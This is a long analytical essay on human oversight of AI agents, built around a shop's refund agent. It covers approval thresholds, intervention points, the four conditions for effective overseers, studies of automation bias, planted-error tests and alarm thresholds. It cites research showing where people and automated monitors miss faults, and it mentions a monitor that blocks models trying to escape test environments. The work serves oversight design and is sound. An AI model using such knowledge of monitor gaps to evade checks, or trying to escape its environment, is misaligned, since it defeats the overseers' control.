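If a clerk needs two minutes to check a claim, 2,000 claims a day take 4,000 minutes, or 66.7 hours of work. That requires nine reviewers on eight-hour shifts, three at a time. About 83 claims arrive each hour and three reviewers can check 90, which leaves little slack for breaks or difficult cases. Since the refunds continue at weekends, the shop would have to employ about 13 people working five shifts a week each, before allowing for holidays.

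At an assumed labour cost of €25 an hour, nine shifts cost €1,800 a day, or 90 cents per refund. Full approval covers this cost only if it stops at least 36 wrong refunds of average size every day. It might stop that many during a fault, but probably not on an ordinary day with a competent agent. Customers would also wait longer for their money.

An approval threshold greatly reduces the work, because a few large refunds account for much of the money. The table assumes that 1,000 of the refunds are for €30 or less and total €18,000 a day, and that reviewers stop every wrong claim they see.

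| Claims that need approval | Checks a day | Hours a day | Money paid without a check, per day | Loss if all unchecked payments are wrong for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 66.7 | €0 | €0 |
| Above €30 | 1,000 | 33.3 | €18,000 | €5,625 |
| Above €100 | 200 | 6.7 | €50,000 | €15,625 |
| None | 0 | 0 | €100,000 | €31,250 |

A threshold of €100 removes nine-tenths of the checks and halves the possible loss. One reviewer can do the work in a single shift if overnight claims can wait until morning. The shift costs €200 a day, so stopping one wrong refund of €250 covers it. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable, which for the refund agent means leaving the claim in the queue.

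The remaining risk is in the small payments. A customer who learns of the threshold can split a €270 claim into three €90 claims, so the shop should also add up each customer's refunds over time. A cap of 100 refunds an hour would not help if wrong refunds replaced correct ones and the total stayed at 83 an hour. To catch that fault, the shop needs to monitor the content of the payments as well as their number.

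The assumption that reviewers stop every wrong claim is also optimistic, and it is false in the case of the broken database. The clerk would look up the order, see the same false record of a return that the agent saw, and approve the refund, so thirteen employees could check every claim and still miss the fault. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies the general problem that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. Approval would catch this fault only if the clerk's screen showed evidence from another source, such as the warehouse's scans of returned parcels.

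### Intervention points for the refund agent

The table answers the pilot list's question about the moments and tools for intervention.

| Intervention point | What the person sees | What the person can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | The agent's tools and permissions; its decisions on a set of old claims; the proposed limits | Refuse to launch; change the limits on amounts, customers or hours | As long as the shop likes |
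| Before an action | One claim above €100, with the complaint, order, warehouse scan and the agent's reason | Refuse the payment; change the amount; override a proposed refusal | As long as the customer can reasonably wait |
| During a run | Number and value of refunds so far; common reasons and products; payments that the shop can still cancel | Interrupt the agent; lower a limit; take over a claim | Under 30 minutes from the first wrong payment |
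| After an action, within 30 minutes | The payment and the claim behind it | Undo the payment | Whatever is left of the 30 minutes |
| After an action, later | A sample of payments and refusals | Override a refusal by paying; change the agent's limits; ask a customer to return money | No fixed deadline, but the shop can no longer cancel payments |

The step in the first row deserves more effort than it usually gets, because the person has plenty of time and every later decision depends on it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent appears in IMDA's framework, repeats this step before every monthly run. The human resources director caps the total bank transfer and specifies which employee records the agent can use, and the hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The refund shop could similarly set a new budget for its agent each day.

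A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a proposed action may have no correct option. For example, if a customer claims €120 but is owed €60, both choices are wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the user to confirm the proposed action. The other returns control to a person, who can modify the details or add context before the action goes ahead.

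During a run, a person may want to correct the agent without halting it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call this steering and treat it as separate from real-time monitoring and later auditing. At the shop, a clerk might tell the agent to send all claims for one brand of headphones to staff and carry on with the rest. The system needs a built-in way for the clerk to do this. Without one, the clerk can only stop all refunds or let them continue and hope the problem is small.

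The shop can also combine monitoring with the power to undo. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person then examines the whole batch. Every 20 minutes, the refund agent could show a clerk the latest 25 small refunds. At 20 seconds each, the clerk would finish in just over eight minutes, slightly before the oldest payment passes the half-hour mark. This would take ten hours a day, compared with 60 for approving the same refunds individually. The clerk couldn't investigate a claim in 20 seconds, but might notice that 11 of the 25 concern the same product.

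### How people supervise agents in practice

Most available data is about programmers, who were among the first to use agents on a large scale. Coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, so their records show how often people grant it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

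Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company also mentions that experienced users may simply give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input.

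The 9% figure is also less reassuring because it mostly measures how often people steer their work and doesn't show how often they prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. An overseer of the refund agent could interrupt fairly often and still miss a serious fault.

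Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its business customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications and sometimes wrongly identified human involvement, so the company treats the 73% as an upper bound. The 0.8% doesn't apply to the refund agent, because every payment it makes becomes irreversible after half an hour. Working habits from Claude Code don't apply either. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, but if nobody looked at the refund agent for 45 minutes, about 21 payments would already be irreversible.

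Later figures suggest that many users had stopped treating permission requests as decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rate was high partly because most requests concern routine commands. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they were evidently willing to refuse when the question was big enough to be worth reading.

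A survey that covers several companies' tools gives a similar picture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Respondents could name more than one way of supervising an agent:

| Way of supervising | Share of survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
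| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |

Only 47.7% of respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully, and one in five approved them by default. These are self-reports, so the true level of care is probably lower. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Still, 76.6% said that they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They seem to be rating actions for severity and reversibility without any formal method.

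The usage figures may already be out of date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A second model examines each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user sees far fewer approval requests. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Many users who want to approve each step now have to choose that setting.

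### Approval or monitoring?

One school of thought holds that a person should approve each consequential step an agent takes, while the other holds that people supervise agents better when they monitor them and can interrupt them.

The case for requiring human approval is strongest when an action can't be undone, because approval is the last chance to prevent a mistake. It also leaves a record of who decided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that major platforms have independently designed agents to pause before a consequential action and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. IMDA also recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as payments.

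In its February study, Anthropic argued against rules that require people to approve every action. It said such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor effectively and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an agent that is more useful when it pauses less. But it is right that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as the refund agent's 66.7 hours of daily checks illustrate.

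"Every action" is a much larger demand than "each consequential step", though, and separating the two resolves part of the dispute. Even after changing its default, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining dispute is whether people are attentive enough to the requests that matter, and whether they would be more attentive if they were only watching. Mitchell and colleagues doubt both. They argue that repeated approval wears down attention, and that passive monitoring leaves people without the understanding they need when they have to step in. They recommend asking for explicit verification before consequential steps, letting the agent act freely within set bounds, and grouping the remaining work for review.

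Two experiments from August 2026 provide evidence on how well approval works. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven excess ones. This group blocked 53.9%, which is similar protection with ten requests instead of 18.

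A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they usually said yes. The comparison is weakened because Yan recruited extra people for this group alone after the initial random assignment. Still, it suggests a risk in approval thresholds. "Ask above €100" is an "ask" rule, so it protects the shop only if the clerk is prepared to refuse. A "never" rule, such as one against paying into an account other than the one the customer paid from, does not depend on how alert the clerk is.

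Human approval did much worse in Anthropic's own experiment. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%.

The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% is large, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants had only to supervise, read descriptions in plain language, and saw an excess action in more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers were doing another task and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Some of Yan's excess actions were also mild enough that a sensible person might welcome them. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. A clerk who approves refunds all day is closer to Anthropic's testers, unless the shop requires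 approval only for a few unusual claims.

Neither experiment tested the arrangement that the second school recommends, in which a person watches the agent work and can stop it. Anthropic compared approval by people with approval by a machine, and Yan compared three ways of granting permission. The main evidence that monitoring works better is therefore that experienced programmers tend to move towards it. This is weak support for a rule about payments, because programmers can test most results and undo most mistakes.

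Even with an automated check, people still have to decide how closely to be involved. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests fail but notes that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage. Companies that use the check seem to combine it with human control. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll firm Gusto who uses it for most work but verifies each step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Engineers at two other firms keep personal control over messages or code reviews that go to other people.

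For the refund agent, the timing test is more useful than the experiments for deciding how closely a person must be involved. Monitoring can protect the small refunds while a clerk is on duty, because the clerk can react within 30 minutes. It can't protect them between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., however good the screen is, so the shop has to hold the payments, pay for a night shift, or accept a possible loss of about €32,000 on the small refunds alone.

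## Who is the overseer, and can that person do the job?

Live monitoring protects the shop's small refunds only if the clerk on duty notices a fault, has permission to stop the payments and does so within 30 minutes. The pilot list included a question about who this "human in control" was. Naming someone is easy, but research on overseers suggests that the named person often lacks the time, information or authority to do the job, and that even a well-placed person can miss an error that looks like ordinary work.

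### What a sufficient answer contains

A weak answer to the pilot list's question can be entirely true even when nobody is watching the payments. The table compares a weak answer with a strong one for the refund agent.

| Part of the answer | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "Customer service monitors the agent." | "The refund overseer on duty." A rota names the person for each of three daily shifts. |
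| Deputy | "Colleagues help out when needed." | The shift leader takes over during breaks, and whenever an alarm goes unanswered for five minutes. |
| Authority | "The overseer reports problems to the manager." | The overseer may halt all payments at once and tells the manager afterwards. |
| Training | "All staff have taken the AI course." | Before a first shift, the overseer works through past faults and stops a test copy of the agent. |
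| Time | "Monitoring is part of the clerks' normal duties." | The overseer has no other duties during the shift. |
| False alarms | No mention | A mistaken stop never counts against the overseer in appraisals or pay. |

The strong answer costs money because the shop needs at least five trained overseers, even before allowing for holidays. Three shifts a day make 21 a week, and each clerk works five. A shop that can't afford five overseers should say so in its answer and hold the night's payments until morning.

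The clerk needs a deputy because a half-hour lunch break is as long as the whole cancellation window. If a fault begins as the clerk leaves for lunch, the first wrong payments become final by the time the clerk returns. The clerk also needs the authority to act without waiting for a manager. If the clerk can deal with a fault in 17 minutes but the manager takes 15 minutes to call back, the total is 32 minutes, which is longer than the window. At three in the morning, the manager may not call back at all.

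The shop can work out how much time the job takes. If the overseer approves about eight large refunds an hour at two minutes each, and checks 75 small ones in batches at 20 seconds each, the two tasks take nearly 42 minutes of every hour. That leaves 18 minutes for breaks and for investigating anything odd, so the overseer can't also answer the phone. If the night shift's large claims wait for the day shift, they add more than two hours of checking. The day overseer then has almost no spare time, so a second person has to help for part of the shift.

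The EDPS briefing on oversight has a useful list of what overseers should learn in training: how the system works, what its failures look like, which actions they can take and with which tools, and whether to worry more about false positives or false negatives. They also need criteria for making discretionary decisions well. Training on failures is probably the most valuable part, since there is some evidence that seeing them in training reduces automation bias. A general course on AI would not show a refund clerk what a false return record looks like.

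People may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system was right. At the shop, a mistaken halt of 20 minutes delays about 28 refunds, which costs €56 if each delay costs €2 in goodwill. A total fault that runs unnoticed for eight hours costs €31,250, so the shop could afford more than 500 false alarms for every such fault that an overseer catches. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people may also leave a bad output alone if overriding it means writing a report. The shop could ask for a short reason after a sample of approvals too, so that approving a payment is not always easier than stopping it.

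### Four conditions, and how each can fail

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions. *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or the effects of its actions. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation, including what to do about it. *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

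EDPS describes a real case that fits each of them. None of these cases involved an AI agent.

| Condition | A failure on record | A failure at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override a system that sorted the unemployed into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. | The stop button works, but only a manager has the password. |
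| Epistemic access | Judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence. | The clerk sees the same false return record as the agent. |
| Self-control | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. | After six quiet hours, the night clerk stops looking at the screen. |
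| Fitting intentions | Staff reviewing automated debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. | The clerk earns a bonus for every refund completed. |

A shop can't make up for a missing condition by strengthening another. If the button does nothing, an alert, well-meaning clerk who sees the fault perfectly can still only watch. Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues don't set that threshold, so a team can use their account to find a gap but not to decide when to stop improving.

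Competence isn't on the list because it affects oversight through the four conditions that are. A competent clerk, for example, understands more and uses the controls better. Training can also help with all four, but a stop button provides only causal power. ALTAI's oversight questions don't cover fatigue or incentives.

Incentives are a particular problem when the overseer also has another job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if a fairer shortlist includes people who look weaker on paper. A refund clerk judged by customer ratings has a similar problem, because customers who receive refunds they aren't owed seldom complain.

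### What experiments with older systems found

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from studies of narrow systems that made one recommendation at a time. EDPS summarises several of these experiments. In one from 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. Wrong machine advice lowered their accuracy when it came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A short reason next to each refund may therefore not keep the clerk alert.

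Part of the cause is rational. Sterz and colleagues explain that people who work with a reliable system have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can grow into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The clerk overseeing a refund agent might therefore become less watchful as the agent improves.

People can also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, by rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) draws on earlier experiments to suggest that untrained overseers may defer too much to the machine, while experts may trust their own judgement too much. A shop might therefore need to train its clerks differently, teaching new ones to question the agent and senior ones to question their own judgement.

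The largest experiment here, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2024), found aversion. It tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some worked alone, some had advice from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

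Participants followed the two systems equally often, so the warning did not make them more cautious. They followed neither system closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the overall result. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. Participants who received advice therefore picked up its bias but earned no more than those without it, although most would have earned more by following it consistently.

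EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy laboratory, concludes from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is fair for the setup in the experiment, but the participants were paid according to how well their chosen applicant performed, and nobody had made them responsible for preventing discrimination. They were closer to the human resources manager with two conflicting duties than to a dedicated overseer. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. The AI was also of an older kind. The team trained small statistical models, known as random forests, on data from 528 people.

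Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on human oversight. The researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and, according to Sterz and colleagues, found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion. Laux reports that Green concluded from the available research that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions such policies give them. Green also worried that a human reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable. The 2022 review covered government algorithms and predates today's agents. Laux notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people did catch a machine's errors. "Mostly unable" is therefore probably too strong as a general rule, but it is a sensible starting assumption for an untested overseer.

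### What happens when people check an AI agent

Agents make the overseer's job harder in at least one respect. A radiologist checks one rating, but an agent's overseer may have to follow dozens of steps, any of which could be wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

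These figures combine the agent's errors with the participants' failure to fix them, and newer agents would probably make fewer errors. The final study is more informative about the people. The researchers built a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85). With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. But the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that a shop could be misled if it judges a new screen by how much the clerks like it.

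People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. At the shop, the agent's reasoning about a false return would also be reasonable. The clerk's screen should therefore show the warehouse scan first, and the agent's explanation second or only on request. For large refunds, the clerk could record a verdict before seeing the agent's. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS both mention this step as a way to protect independent judgement, though it takes time and people tend to like such systems less.

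Whether an overseer catches an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that made a check fail visibly. The study recorded participants' actions, gaze, heart activity and confidence. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, or found the evidence and misread it. The false refunds are silent defects because the records all agree and no payment fails.

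Being busy doesn't guarantee that a person is checking the AI's work either. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard about long exchanges in which the user did little except approve steps or tell the AI to fix something. A manager who counts a clerk's clicks would learn little about whether the clerk is checking anything.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people must therefore supervise agents while they work. The browser study supports the first claim more clearly than the second, because its participants could watch the agent live and still missed errors. But they were doing three tasks at once, so a dedicated overseer might do better.

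It is hard to know how much better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the research on oversight as mostly conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The experiments on permission requests have the same limitation, and their results varied widely. None of these studies followed a professional overseer through months of shifts. A shop therefore can't look up how many errors its clerks will catch and has to measure this itself.

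### Does naming an overseer just name someone to blame?

One objection to the whole approach is that it may protect the organisation more than its customers. EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls some human operators *moral crumple zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator nearest a failure takes the blame for it, which protects the technical system.

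Suppose the database fault happens at night and costs the shop €31,250. The incident report correctly records that the overseer on duty failed to act. The shop then need not ask why the screen showed nothing unusual, and the software firm can cite the same finding to avoid blame. Neither has much reason to change anything before the next fault. On this view, a form that names an overseer is worse than a blank one, because the name makes it look as if someone controls the system when nobody does.

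The argument is convincing about overseers who are named but given no power, but it is weaker as a reason to name nobody. A shop that names nobody can still blame the clerk who was on shift, and that clerk would have no document granting the right to stop the agent.

The four conditions are a better way to decide who deserves blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. The night clerk who saw a false but flawless record lacked epistemic access. The manager who knew about the warehouse scans and chose to leave them off the screen may have had all three. Sterz and colleagues warn that courts may define responsibility differently, but a shop can use their definition in its own reviews. It can also name a second person on the form, the manager who has to provide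 the overseer's time, tools and authority.

Laux moves the problem from the individual to the institution. Overseers will sometimes lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so an organisation should plan for their failure from the start, much as democracies limit the power of officials instead of relying on their virtue. Laux distinguishes *first-degree* overseers, who help determine a decision, from *second-degree* overseers, who correct it afterwards. The clerk who approves a €250 refund is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who checks last week's approvals is a second-degree one. Six principles then build distrust into the arrangement:

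- *Justification*: the organisation shows that its overseers can do the job.
- *Periodic mandates*: auditors rotate, so they don't become too close to the people they check.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide, which weakens the effect of one person's bias or self-interest.
- *Limited powers*: no oversight body can take over every decision.
- *Accountability*: affected people can appeal or go to court.
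- *Transparency*: the organisation discloses how its oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux wrote these measures mainly for public institutions, and an organisation with five overseers could not adopt them all. Some also conflict, since an auditor who rotates out takes their experience with them. Laux considers two people almost always too few to gain much accuracy from pooling judgements. If the second clerk sees the first clerk's verdict, the second judgement may not be independent. The EDPS adds that institutional distrust may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased, which fits the interviewees who put their company first.

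Laux also considers making overseers liable for intentional or negligent failures. This could bring back the moral crumple zone, because a clerk who had no working way to intervene can look negligent in hindsight. Liability would be fairer if the organisation first had to prove that the clerk had the means to act.

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. One of the seminar's working groups described human oversight as the last layer of risk reduction, which depends on the other safeguards and may be spread over several people. If so, a fault that reaches the clerk has already got past the tests, the payment limits and the database checks, and a review that examines only the clerk misses most of the failures.

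### How to test an overseer

The simplest way to test an overseer is to plant errors. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on their responses. According to EDPS, the method also helps keep people attentive.

The shop could add two false claims a day to the 200 large ones, using test accounts so that it loses no money if the clerk misses one. The false claims should resemble the faults the shop is most worried about. For example, a claim with a normal order record but no warehouse scan would show whether the clerk is checking carefully. A claim for €9,000 would be a poor test because even a careless clerk would notice it.

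Two numbers summarise the results. The *hit rate* is the share of planted errors that the clerk stops, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct claims that the clerk stops. The shop needs both, because a clerk who refuses everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory combines them into a measure of how well someone can tell good claims from bad:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

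where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A clerk who stops 80% of the planted errors and 5% of correct claims has a *d′* of about 2.5. A colleague who stops 90% and 40% catches more errors but has a *d′* of only 1.5, and is therefore more cautious but less discerning. The shop might still prefer the cautious clerk if delays are cheap. What the second clerk probably needs is better evidence on the screen, not a lecture about vigilance.

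Nobody should punish false alarms, because even a good clerk can raise more false alarms than correct ones. In the same example, if two of the 200 large claims are wrong, the more discerning clerk catches 1.6 of them on an average day and also stops about ten correct claims, so roughly six out of seven stops are mistakes.

Small tests can mislead. If a clerk catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If the clerk catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Planting 100 errors at two a day takes 50 days. The shop could plant more each day, but frequent errors would keep the clerks unusually alert and make them look better at catching errors than they normally are.

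A high agreement rate can't replace this test, because it could mean either that the tool is good or that its overseers are inattentive. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As EDPS acknowledges, that may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about how independently the officers were judging. Planted errors can show whether overseers are inattentive, because someone knows the right answer beforehand.

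The shop also needs timed drills, because hit rates don't measure whether the overseer can act in time. Without warning, a manager simulates the database fault in a test copy that feeds the clerk's normal screen, and records when the clerk notices, decides and finishes cancelling the payments. Some drills should take place at night, during a lunch break or when the regular manager is unreachable, since that is when the deputy and the authority to stop matter. The useful figure is the share of drills completed within 30 minutes, because an average can hide failures. Eight drills of 11 minutes and two of 40 average about 17 minutes, even though two of the ten missed the 30-minute window.

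Langer and colleagues list further measures from the seminar, including time to resolution, whether interventions follow the agreed procedure, the overseer's mental workload, the cost, and how the system performs with and without oversight. The last measure could show that the clerks' overrides are wrong more often than the agent's decisions, in which case the shop is paying for oversight that makes its refunds worse.

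A checklist item can't reveal any of this. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of possible items under the AI Act: someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. The shop could truthfully tick all three even if its clerk misses every silent fault, because they record what the shop has provided without testing what the clerk can do with it. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best available.

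They don't recommend testing everything. Proper experiments need people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing where a checklist gives no clear result. The shop could do this simply by keeping ALTAI's question about training and writing two figures beside the "yes": the share of planted errors caught in the past quarter and the share of drills completed within 30 minutes, each broken down by shift. It should measure both again whenever the agent changes or a new clerk joins the rota.

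## How is a fault noticed, and what happens next?

Even a trained overseer with the authority to stop the refund agent can't act on a fault that never appears on the screen. A shop could answer yes to ALTAI's question about detection and response even if all it had was an e-mail address for complaints. A useful answer lists the sources of warning, the faults each would miss, the level at which each raises an alarm, and what the person who receives the alarm does next.

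### Where warnings come from

The most basic source is the log, a record of what the system did. For each refund, the shop should log the complaint, the records the agent looked up, its decision and reason, the version of the agent in use, and anything a clerk did. The log should also include the warehouse's scans of returned parcels, because the agent's account would repeat the false returns from the broken database. Without logs, nobody can reconstruct a fault afterwards. But nobody will notice a fault from the log until somebody reads it or writes a program to check it.

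Limits on quantities and rates are the simplest alarms. A cap of 100 refunds an hour would catch an agent that pays the same claim over and over, but it would miss any fault that replaces correct refunds with wrong ones without changing the total. Limits per customer, product or bank account catch more, since faults and fraud tend to be concentrated in particular ones even when the totals look normal.

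*Statistical drift* is a gradual change in a system's inputs or outputs. The shop could compare the share of claims the agent approves this week with the share in a reference period. That might reveal a slow change that no single payment would, but weekly averages are far too slow for a 30-minute cancellation window. The reference period also has to stay fixed. If the approval share rises by one percentage point a week and the shop compares each week only with the one before, an alarm set at three points will never sound, even though the share has risen by ten points after ten weeks. Legitimate changes can also trigger these alarms, for instance when customers return Christmas presents in January.

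An automated monitor examines individual actions, using fixed rules or a second AI model that reads the agent's steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which looks at actions afterwards, from blocking interventions, which can prevent them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a blocking monitor that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Any such monitor is limited by what its designers thought to look for and by the information it receives.

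Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, but they are slow to arrive, and customers who were paid too much seldom complain. Staff and outsiders who notice something odd also need an address to write to, and whoever reads those messages needs to be able to contact the overseer directly.

### How to set a threshold

Suppose, for example, that 4% of correct refunds have no warehouse scan, because a scanner failed or the goods never reached the customer. The shop checks refunds in blocks of 14, about ten minutes' worth, and sounds an alarm if too many in a block lack a scan. An ordinary block contains an average of 0.56 refunds without a scan. If the database fails completely, every refund in the block lacks one, so almost any threshold would detect the failure.

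Partial faults are harder. If one payment in ten is wrong, about 13.6% of refunds lack a scan, and many blocks still look ordinary. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible count, on the assumption that refunds lack scans independently of one another:

| Missing scans that trigger the alarm | False alarms | Average time to alarm in a partial fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 14 | 2.4 a day | 34 minutes |
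| 4 of 14 | One every 4 days | 1.5 hours |
| 5 of 14 | One every 46 days | 5.2 hours |

The right threshold depends on what the alarm does. If each alarm automatically halted payments for 20 minutes, costing €56 in goodwill, a threshold of three would cost the shop about €134 a day in false alarms. A threshold of five would cost little more than €1 a day, but a partial fault would run for hours and lose nearly €2,000. The shop can use both thresholds, alerting the clerk, who needs a few minutes to look, after three missing scans and halting payments automatically after five.

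Even the threshold of three takes slightly longer to reach, on average, than the cancellation window lasts, so the shop will often lose the first few wrong payments of a partial fault. The assumption of independence is also too optimistic, because one broken scanner affects many refunds at once and its false alarms arrive in clusters. The shop should test its thresholds on several months of old refunds before relying on them, and an overseer who is tired of the alarms should not be able to raise a threshold alone.

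### Why most alerts are false

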